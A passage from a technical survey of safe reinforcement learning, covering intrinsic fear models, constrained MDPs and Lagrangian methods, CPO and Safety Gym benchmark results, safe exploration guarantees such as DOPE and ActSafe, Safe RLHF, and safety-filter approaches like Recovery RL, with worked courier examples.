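Object-Focused Q-learning uses risk to rule out actions instead of subtracting it from reward. It rules out every action whose value under random moves falls below a threshold for at least one object in view. From the remaining actions, it picks the one with the highest value under the best policy for any single object. If every action is ruled out, it chooses among all of them.

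This has the form of a veto, but the agent adjusts each threshold to increase its total reward, including penalties. It tries values about 10% higher and lower, plays a batch of episodes with each, and keeps whichever earns the most. The agent therefore ends up accepting whatever level of danger gives it the most total reward, and nobody sets a limit on that level.

Cobo and colleagues report that their agent outperformed simpler ways of combining Q-functions for separate objects. One such method always follows the object with the highest value. In *Space Invaders*, it would ignore bombs, because there is always an enemy worth shooting and a bomb never has a positive value.

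### Remembering rare disasters

An agent can forget the dangers it has learned to avoid. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network and trains it on samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves that typically keeps only the recent ones. Once the agent has learned to avoid an accident, uneventful moves replace the old accidents in the buffer. The network's value estimates for dangerous states can then rise until the agent returns to those states and has another accident.

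*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) compares an agent that forgets accidents once they leave its replay buffer to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to remember that it shouldn't. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it affects training only while the accident is in the buffer. Storing every move forever wouldn't either, because accidents would make up a shrinking share of the samples.

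*Intrinsic fear* adds a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of moves, called the *fear radius*. The designer needs a way to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened, but doesn't need to know in advance where the dangers are.

When a catastrophe occurs, the agent puts the states within a set number of steps before it, called the fear radius, into a *danger buffer* and the episode's earlier states into a *safe buffer*. With a fear radius of 5, a courier hit by a van on its 30th move would store the last five states before the collision as dangerous and the first 25 as safe. If the van hit it on the third move, every state of the episode would go into the danger buffer.

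After each move, the agent trains the fear model on a batch that contains equal numbers of dangerous states, labeled 1, and safe states, labeled 0. The agent never discards anything from the danger buffer, which stays manageable because catastrophes are rare. The fear model therefore keeps training on dangerous states even if the last accident happened a million moves ago. A successor to MaxPain, described in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024), similarly sorts experience into separate replay buffers for reward and punishment. It performed well at steering a simulated Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, through mazes.

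The DQN then learns from a target that includes a penalty for fear. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the target for Q(s, a) is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda_F\, F(s')$$

where F(s′) is the fear model's output and $\lambda_F$, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. (Lipton and colleagues omit γ here but include it in their definition of Q-learning.) Suppose the reward is 0, the best next action has an estimate of 8, and the fear model gives a probability of 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and a fear factor of 5, the target is 7.2 − 3 = 4.2. If the move ends the episode, the target is simply $r - \lambda_F$. The fear factor starts at zero and rises gradually to its full value, which made training more stable.

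Torrey's agent keeps reward and risk separate until it chooses an action. Intrinsic fear combines them earlier, in the Q-values, so a designer who wants a more cautious agent has to retrain it. Its advantage is that the penalty applies several moves before a catastrophe, so the agent doesn't have to wait for Q-value updates to carry the penalty back one move at a time.

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*, to expose the forgetting problem. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more per move the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge. The solution is to climb below a certain height and descend above it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it began to climb all the time. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

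In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a DQN kept failing at a constant rate. Agents with intrinsic fear did far better, but only with a large enough fear radius. With a small radius, some survived for millions of moves while others failed again and again. In the runs that kept failing, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. A radius of 20 gave the agent time to react.

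Lipton and colleagues also tried giving an ordinary DQN extra practice on catastrophic states, and it did no better than before. They mention this test only briefly and give no figures, but the result suggests that replaying catastrophes isn't enough, and that their agent benefits from learning which states come before one.

The remaining tests used three Atari games, with every lost life labeled as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, intrinsic fear led to higher scores and fewer lost lives. In *Freeway*, an ordinary DQN scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In *Seaquest*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more points but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade lives for points, like the car in OpenAI's example that earns enough to pay its fines.

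### How much return the penalty can cost

An obvious objection is that the penalty changes the task. An agent that maximises reward minus fear is not maximising reward, and it may avoid useful states because the fear model considers them dangerous. Lipton and colleagues respond with a bound on the loss. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $p_D$ be the probability that the best policy for the original task is in a dangerous state. If η is the average reward per step in the original task, π* is the best policy for that task, and $\pi_F$ is the best policy for the task with fear, then

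$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi_F) \le \lambda_F\, p_D$$

The proof starts with π* in the task with fear, where the penalties lower its reward by at most $\lambda_F p_D$ per step. By definition, $\pi_F$ does at least as well as π* in that task. Removing the penalties cannot lower the score of $\pi_F$, so in the original task it falls short of π* by at most $\lambda_F p_D$ per step.

Whether this answers the objection depends on the fear factor and on how often the best policy is in danger. Lipton and colleagues used a fear factor of 0.5 for the Atari games. If the best policy spends 1% of its time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, out of a possible 1. For *Adventure Seeker* they used a fear factor of 40. With that factor, the same 1% allows a loss of up to 0.4 per step, and above 2.5% the bound no longer rules out losing all the reward.

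The bound is therefore reassuring only when a good policy rarely needs to go near danger. This might be true of a cleaning robot that has no reason to approach the stairs, but it isn't true of a courier that has to cross busy roads. It may not even be true of *Adventure Seeker*, where the reward keeps rising until the player reaches the edge. The method may still work on tasks where the guarantee doesn't hold. Intrinsic fear helped most in *Freeway*, which probably violates the condition because the chicken can only score by walking through traffic.

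The bound also requires an accurate fear model and an agent that has found the best policy for the task with fear. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks as the number of labeled states grows. But the proof involves a large constant, so for a fear model with a VC dimension (a measure of how complex a pattern it can fit) of 100, the bound on its error stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the agent has labeled more than 320,000 states. The labeled states must also resemble the ones the agent will visit later, which change as its policy changes. Lipton and colleagues add a term for this in an appendix.

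Both theorems limit how much return the agent can lose but not how many catastrophes it has, so they are compatible with what happened in *Seaquest*.

### Fear learned from examples

An agent with intrinsic fear must experience catastrophes before it can learn to fear them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave their learner examples of danger beforehand. They recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches a danger and 38 in which it moves in some other direction. A network with an external memory compares the learner's three most recent views with these examples. If the resemblance to the dangerous sequences passes a threshold, the learner receives a negative reward.

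They tested this in *Sidewalk*, a simulated street scene in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. It earns a reward for reaching a goal, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. Walking into the street ends the episode early, with no penalty to signal that anything went wrong. All the agents learned with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The results are averages over five runs and 1,000 episodes:

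| Agent | Episode length (steps) | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 | none |
| Fear based on single views | 60.8 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Fear based on sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Fear based on sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Fear based on sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

At the low and middle thresholds, episodes were 12% and 18% longer than without fear, which suggests that the agents avoided the street for longer. At the highest threshold, episodes were slightly shorter. Sanchez and colleagues say their agent can solve such environments, but on average it earned almost no task reward at any threshold, while an earlier method that relied on a known optimal policy earned 0.769. The experiment shows that an agent can learn some caution from a few dozen examples, but it doesn't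 show that the agent can complete its task while staying cautious.

The agent whose fear was based on single views shows how badly a penalty can distort a task. Its fear never switched off completely, so it received a small penalty at every step, and the best way to stop the penalties was to end the episode. Its episodes were about half as long as those of the agent with no fear. In effect, every state counted as dangerous, and Lipton and colleagues' bound gives the least protection in that situation.

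### Fear that fades as outcomes become predictable

The right amount of fear may also depend on how well the agent knows its environment. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) asked whether it helps to reduce the influence of fear as uncertainty falls, and whether people do this. They drew on a distinction in psychology between *instrumental* learning, which is about the consequences of actions, and *Pavlovian* learning, which associates a situation with pain and triggers an automatic response, such as pulling one's hand away.

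Their model contains both. The instrumental system is an ordinary Q-learner that combines rewards and punishments. The Pavlovian system learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, and it pushes the agent towards actions that withdraw from danger. A weight ω between 0 and 1 determines how much influence the Pavlovian system has. In the flexible version of the model,

$$\omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

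where Ω is a running average of the size of the agent's recent prediction errors and κ is a scaling constant. Frequent surprises make the agent more fearful, and its fear fades as its predictions improve. Torrey's agent relaxes whether or not its predictions improve.

Mahajan and colleagues first simulated a grid world in which one move in ten went wrong, the goal gave a reward of 1, and certain cells gave a pain of 0.1. Over 1,000 episodes, agents with a fixed ω of up to 0.5 suffered less pain than a purely instrumental agent but took more steps to reach the goal. With ω fixed at 0.9, fear was so strong that the agent did badly on both measures. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and much faster.

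A second simulation offered a small reward on one side of a maze and a larger one on the other, behind a patch of painful cells. The larger reward was still slightly better after subtracting the pain. An instrumental agent chose the two about equally often, but agents with strong fear settled for the smaller one. The agent stores pain separately from reward, so a large reward cannot cancel the memory of the pain. Mahajan and colleagues see this as a soft limit on losses. Fear also distorts the task here, since the agent gives up the better option.

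Several features of the simulations favor the flexible agent. Mahajan and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment and judged it by the same trade-off between pain and speed that they used for tuning. They claim only that suitable settings exist. In the first grid world, its ω settled at 0.42, but they compared it only with fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so a fixed value near 0.42 might have done nearly as well. The agents with fear also knew from the start which moves would take them away from danger, because they had practiced in the same environment with only punishments. Mahajan and colleagues treat this practice as a stand-in for evolution. A robot would have to get the same knowledge some other way, and the 1,000 episodes don't include any pain suffered during the practice.

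They then tested the model on people, analysing data from 28 of the 30 adults they recruited. One had withdrawn and another turned out to have a chronic pain condition. In virtual reality, each participant met 240 jellyfish in four colors and had to touch each one or pull back. The wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock. For two of the colors, shocks came half the time in the first half of the experiment, whatever the participant did, but in the second half the right choice prevented them 80% of the time. If fear depends on uncertainty, participants should have pulled back too readily at first and less so later.

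Direct tests of their behavior did not confirm this. The tendency to pull back too often in the first half narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504). The predicted decline in this tendency did not appear in their choices (p = 0.76) and was not clear in their reaction times (p = 0.15). Mahajan and colleagues attribute these results to noisy measures, which cannot distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one.

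Their evidence for flexible fear comes from comparing how well different models predict the choices, using a score on which lower is better. A simple learner scored 8,202, and adding a general preference for touching or pulling back reduced this to 7,960. A fixed amount of fear lowered it only to 7,948, while flexible fear lowered it to 7,864. The ranking was the same for models that also predicted reaction times. Flexible fear therefore describes the data better than fixed fear, but uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so any influence that wore off with practice might fit about as well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include cues that become less predictable over time.

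The study supports adjusting fear according to uncertainty more strongly than it supports having a separate fear system. Mahajan and colleagues do not claim that a separate system is necessary, and they say that an instrumental system more sensitive to punishment might produce similar behavior. They favor a separate system partly because researchers have identified brain regions involved in Pavlovian fear. That is a reason to expect such a system in people, but it does not justify building one into a machine.

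## Constrained reinforcement learning, which sets a limit on danger

For most of the agents described so far, the designer chooses how heavily danger counts, by setting a risk weight, a fear factor or something similar, and finds out only after training how much harm results. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead decides how much harm is acceptable, and the agent collects as much reward as it can without exceeding that limit. An early example was Geibel and Wysotzki's tank controller, which was allowed to fail in up to 10% of runs.

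### Maximising reward within a limit

The formal version of this idea is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit d, and asks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

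where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and $c_t$ is the cost of move t. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Some versions leave the cost undiscounted, as do the courier examples below.

Without a collision penalty, the courier's short route is worth 7.29 and has a 10% chance of a collision, while its safe long route is worth 5.31. Suppose the owner sets the limit d at 0.05. The short route has an expected cost of 0.10, which exceeds the limit, and the long route has an expected cost of 0. The best policy chooses each route at random half the time, which has an expected cost of exactly 0.05 and is worth 6.30.

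An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that chooses actions without randomness. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) points out that in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. Q-learning relies on the rule that an action is worth its reward plus the value of the best next action. A CMDP has no equivalent rule, because the best action in one state depends on how much of the limit the policy uses up in other states.

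*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that trains a set of policies and draws one at random at the start of each episode. In a grid world, the algorithm kept the probability of hitting a rock below a threshold while also making the agent spread its visits across the grid.

### Adjusting the price of a collision

The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets the algorithm find the size. The agent maximises J(π) − λJ_c(π), where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the current price of one unit of cost. After measuring how much cost the policy incurs, the algorithm changes the price:

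$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a speed that depends on the step size α.

Suppose α is 200, λ starts at 0, and the courier relearns its best policy after every change in λ. It first takes the short route, with an expected cost of 0.10. The first update gives λ = 0 + 200 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 10. The short route now scores 7.29 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.29, still above the long route's 5.31, so the courier keeps taking it. The second update gives λ = 10 + 10 = 20. The short route's score drops to 5.29, and the courier switches to the long one. The algorithm has found a large enough penalty without being given the probability of a collision.

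But the cost is now 0, so the next update lowers λ to 10 and the courier goes back to the short route. From then on it alternates between the two routes. Its average cost matches the limit, but in every other round it follows a policy with twice the permitted cost. A smaller step size doesn't fix this. With α at 20, the courier takes the short route for 20 rounds before it first switches.

Real systems change the policy and the penalty multiplier together in small steps, but their costs can still swing around the limit. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) reduced these swings with methods from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts late and stays high after the cost has fallen. Adding a term based on the current excess damped the swings, and a further term based on how fast the cost is changing could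 keep the cost from overshooting the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy used in training, including the early ones, within the limit or close to it. An agent cannot measure a new policy's cost without trying it, so CPO predicts the cost using data from the current policy. These predictions are reliable only for similar policies. CPO therefore confines each update to a *trust region*, the set of policies whose choices differ from the current policy's by no more than a small amount δ.

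The prediction uses the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the current policy's average choice in the same state. CPO keeps one advantage function for reward, A, and one for cost, $A_c$. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it moves to the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

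where the states come from the current policy, the actions come from the new one, and D measures the average difference between the two. In effect, CPO works out a fresh multiplier at every update, so the price of cost never lags behind the agent's behavior. If the policy is over the limit and no permitted step would bring it back, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.

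Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact solution can overshoot the limit by only a bounded amount:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The guarantee can be too loose to limit collisions. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and $\epsilon_c$ = 0.1, the permitted overshoot is about 1.27 collisions per trip, but a trip ends at the first collision and so can have at most one. With γ = 0.99, the permitted overshoot is about 140. The evidence that CPO keeps costs down therefore has to come from experiments.

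In the first experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples without touching bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. With the Lagrangian method, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe, but could greatly reduce its return.

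In most of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues also used a learned estimate of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added it to the cost. This gave CPO a safety margin and an earlier warning, which almost entirely made up for its approximation errors.

### Safety Gym and the case for a standard

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which accompanied Safety Gym, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. Safety engineers already work by identifying hazards and keeping systems away from them, and a designer can state an acceptable level of harm without knowing which penalty would produce it. Safety requirements also tend to have a point beyond which reducing harm further makes no practical difference. A limit expresses that point, unlike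 a weighted sum of reward and cost.

They also argued for separating "do"s from "don't"s, much as Torrey separates objectives from anti-objectives. A reward function for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. This was a conjecture about what would transfer between tasks, and they didn't test it.

Critics objected that constraints only move the problem, since a designer who can write a bad reward function can also write a bad cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that an agent can learn costs from human data, as it can learn rewards. Constraints are therefore compatible with learning from human data, but the objection remains because a learned cost function can also overlook a danger.

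Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. The robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving "gremlins". The layout changes in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a safe path. By default, each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They recorded the final policy's return and cost, as well as the *cost rate*, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps.

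They tested two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 environments relative to PPO. "Excess cost" is the cost above the limit at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
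| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, while CPO still had more than half of PPO's excess cost. OpenAI noted that this overturned the earlier result. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new environments were harder. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because they left out the learned risk estimate that helped CPO in 2017, tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and trained only three agents per environment.

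Staying near the limit also reduced the Lagrangian agents' return to between a quarter and a third of PPO's. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since PPO earned part of its return by acting unsafely, but nobody knows how much a perfect safe policy could earn in these environments. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of PPO's return. Unconstrained agents easily learned to walk with the same robot.

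### Results since 2025

Several recent papers test their methods on *Safety Gymnasium*, a 2023 suite that *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes as a modern successor to Safety Gym. Other recent suites include *GUARD* (2023) and *CRAX* (2026), which is designed to make benchmarking faster. CPO remains a reference point for new algorithms, such as the one in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

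Meeting even the old limit of 25 is still difficult. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it for navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium. Two of the algorithms tested for comparison, PCPO and IPO, earned higher returns but failed to find a policy within the limit. PCPO, which is based on CPO, first takes the step that most improves reward and then moves the policy back towards the permitted set. The paper's algorithm kept to the limit better than the others, but with the setting chosen for these tasks, it still often broke the constraint.

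*SB-TRPO* (2025) compared its method with ten constrained algorithms on the more cluttered tasks, with the limit on danger set to zero. A method was eligible for best reward if at least half of its episodes were safe. That is a modest requirement for a limit of zero, which suggests that the field is still far from reliably avoiding harm in these tasks.

Safety during training is even rarer. *ProSh* (2025) compared its method with five constrained algorithms, including CPO and two Lagrangian methods, in six environments. In most cases, only one of the five, PPO-Saute, was safe during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* found that blocking unsafe actions, an approach covered in the next section, could greatly reduce violations during training and still match the returns of constrained algorithms.

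### Staying within the limit from the first episode

The Lagrangian method guarantees at most that the policy will satisfy the limit once learning has converged. In the courier example, the first two policies inevitably broke the limit, because λ rises only after a policy exceeds it.

Benchmark results often leave out such early violations. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) says that many benchmark studies look at the return and cost of the final policy, although Ray and colleagues also recommended reporting the cost rate. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists the leading deep-learning methods for CMDPs, including CPO, and concludes that none of them ensures safety during learning.

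DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, does give such a guarantee for small problems. Like the agent of Wendl and colleagues, it must start with a policy that is already safe, called the *safe baseline policy*. It must also be given that policy's expected cost, which has to be strictly below the limit. Without a baseline, an agent can learn which policies are safe only by trying some that may not be.

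DOPE then uses the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit to explore. It keeps its cost estimates pessimistic by adding a margin to the estimated cost of every action, and the margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the courier's baseline route has a cost of 0.01, and the courier has never entered a certain alley. In a simplified version of the method, the margin for the alley is 1 before the first visit and 1/√n after n visits.

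| Safe visits to the alley | Cost the courier must assume | Share of trips on which it may use the alley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 100% |

Even if the alley is fatal every time, using it on 4% of trips keeps the expected cost below 0.05. If the baseline's expected cost had already equaled the limit, the courier could never have tried the alley.

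Pessimism alone would keep the agent close to its baseline, because unfamiliar actions get high estimates of danger. DOPE counters this with two kinds of optimism. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions, and the bonus is larger when the baseline's danger is closer to the limit. It also plans as if the environment were the most favorable one consistent with the data. Bura and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy used in training stays within the limit. The total return lost while learning grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

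At the start, the margins are so wide that no new policy passes, and the agent can only repeat its baseline. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes before this changes is

$$K_0 \approx \frac{S^2 A H^4}{(d - d_b)^2}$$

for S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a baseline cost of $d_b$. The smaller of two test problems in the main paper had three states, two actions, six steps, a limit of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6, which gives about 4,000 episodes. The larger, with 21 states and ten steps, gives about 550,000. Halving the gap between the baseline and the limit would quadruple these numbers.

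Averaged over 20 runs, DOPE stayed within the limit throughout both tests, while an algorithm without pessimism broke it badly. A pessimistic algorithm with only the reward bonus was also safe but kept using its baseline much longer. Neither problem involved physical danger. In the larger one, a device streamed media over a wireless link, and the limit applied to its use of a fast, expensive service. These tests support the theory, but a robot with cameras and joints has far too many states for DOPE's tables.

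ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, extends the approach to continuous problems. It starts with a set of policies already known to be safe, possibly from a simulator or demonstrations. It learns a model of the environment and estimates the model's uncertainty. For each policy, it assumes the highest expected cost that any plausible version of the model predicts. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and chooses the safe policies expected to provide the most information about the environment. As the uncertainty falls, it can certify similar policies as safe and add them to the set. An agent that only pursued reward might never expand the set, and would then miss the best policy if it lay outside.

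The proof covers an idealised version of the method, with a specific kind of statistical model and smooth dynamics. The practical version uses neural networks and can learn from camera images. It had significantly fewer violations than competing methods in difficult exploration tasks. This is useful evidence, but it is weaker than the guarantee.

### Rare disasters hidden in an average

All of these guarantees limit only the expected cost, so they can allow harm to be concentrated in rare situations. Suppose the courier never collides in clear weather but always collides in fog, and one trip in 1,000 is foggy. Its expected cost is 0.001, far below the limit, so the CMDP does not require it to change its behavior in fog. A mixture of policies, as in the method of Miryoosefi and colleagues, can similarly satisfy a limit by using a safe policy in most episodes and a dangerous one in a few.

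Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, raise this objection with self-driving cars in mind. Their *uniformly constrained* problem replaces the limit on the average with

$$Q_c(s,a) \le d \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ that the policy can reach}$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected future cost after taking action a in state s. The courier's fog policy now fails, because its expected cost in fog is 1. Other ways to tighten the limit include bounding the probability of a very costly episode or the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure discussed under risk-sensitive methods.

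The uniform limit, read strictly, can be impossible to meet. If a van driver could, in rare cases, make a collision almost certain, a policy with even a tiny chance of encountering that situation would violate the limit, so the courier would have to stay off the road.

Zhou and colleagues propose a more forgiving training method, *Objective Suppression*. In theory, every combination of state and action needs its own multiplier. Objective Suppression replaces these multipliers with a formula based on a safety critic, a learned estimate of $Q_c$. The formula scales the influence of the task reward by $\exp(-\kappa\, Q_c)$, where κ is a constant. With κ = 5, the reward keeps about 61% of its influence when the estimated cost is 0.1 but only about 1% when it is 0.9, so a car in serious danger learns almost entirely from the costs.

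They combined this with an existing method that hands control to a recovery policy when danger is high. In a simulation with a four-legged robot and moving obstacles, collisions fell by 33%, and in a driving simulator, constraint violations fell by at least half, without a large loss of return. These improvements are substantial but don't establish that the uniform limit holds. The training signal still averages over the states the agent visits, so a situation that arises once in 1,000 trips has little effect on it, and the safety critic has few examples for estimating the danger of that situation. The critic also learns alongside the policy, without prior demonstrations, so it offers little protection early in training.

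### Learned costs for language models

Chatbots became a prominent application of the suggestion that an agent could learn costs from human data. Developers commonly train a language model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. However, a single preference mixes judgments of helpfulness and harm, and the more helpful answer may be the more harmful one, as when a user asks how to make a poison.

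In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. They then used a Lagrangian method to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. After three rounds of training, human judges rated the model as more helpful and less harmful than the starting model.

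Safe exploration is less of a concern here, because the language model can produce harmful answers during training without the public seeing them. The problem with averages remains, and negative costs make it worse, since very harmless answers can offset a harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. The same limit applied to each answer would reject the harmful one.

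## Letting a risk estimate overrule the agent

A limit on average harm does not rule out any particular action. Another family of methods checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces it if it looks too dangerous. The *task policy* chooses actions to earn reward, and a separate component, called a shield or safety filter, assesses only their danger and can override the task policy.

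Engineers have long built these systems by hand, including the robot helicopter's automatic climb. In newer systems, the agent learns when to intervene and usually also what to do instead. Torrey's agent is a partial example, because it rules out riskier actions only when it explores.

### Propose, check, replace

Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. A safety critic estimates how likely the action is to lead to failure.
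3. If the estimate is no higher than a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes a different one.
4. The agent records the outcome, including any failure, and uses it to update both the critic and the task policy.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train their critic much as Q-learning trains a Q-function. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, the critic's estimate for that action moves towards the target

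$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$$

where c is 1 if s is itself a failure and 0 otherwise, a′ is the next action, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a separate discount factor for danger. Because an episode ends at the first failure, the true value can never exceed 1. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, it is the probability that the agent will ever fail, which is how Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk.

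Suppose a crossing has three states: the kerb, the road and a collision. Once the courier is in the road it can only keep going, and a van hits it one time in 20. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1 and the collision has a value of 1. Going on from the road then has a value of 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045, and stepping off the kerb has a value of 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.0405. A critic with these values would allow the crossing, because both actions are below the threshold.

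But the courier has to learn them. Suppose its estimates for both moves start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and it happens to meet a van on its first trip.

| Trip | What happens | Estimate for stepping off the kerb | Estimate for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Safe crossing | 0.2025 | 0.225 |
| 3 | The critic blocks the crossing | 0.2025 | 0.225 |

The collision moves the risk estimate for continuing to cross halfway to 0.9, which brings it to 0.45. The estimate for stepping off the kerb doesn't rise until the second trip, when it moves halfway to 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. On the third trip, that estimate is over the threshold, so the courier stays on the kerb. The courier then gathers no more evidence about the crossing, so the estimate stays at five times the true value.

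Discounting can cause the opposite mistake. A collision certain to happen in 22 moves has a value of 0.9²², or about 0.098, which falls below the same threshold. Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives earlier warnings, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, the estimated danger spread so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

The estimate also depends on what the filter will do later, because a′ is the action the whole system takes, which may be the filter's replacement. If the courier could turn back in the road and the filter reliably made it do so whenever a van came, stepping off the kerb would count as nearly safe.

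### Where the replacement comes from

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes an early version of this approach, tested on a simplified gas turbine simulation. A *safety function* rates how safe a state is, and a *backup policy* leads the turbine from a critical state back to a safe one. The learner can try unfamiliar actions as long as the backup policy can still bring the turbine back. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) lists it among methods that use Q-learning both to estimate risk and to derive a rescue policy.

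Three methods from 2020 brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced *Safety Q-functions for RL* (SQRL). If the critic rejects an action, the task policy samples new actions until one passes, without using a backup policy. In a simulated task called Drunk Spider, SQRL and the methods it was compared with all learned to perform well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%.

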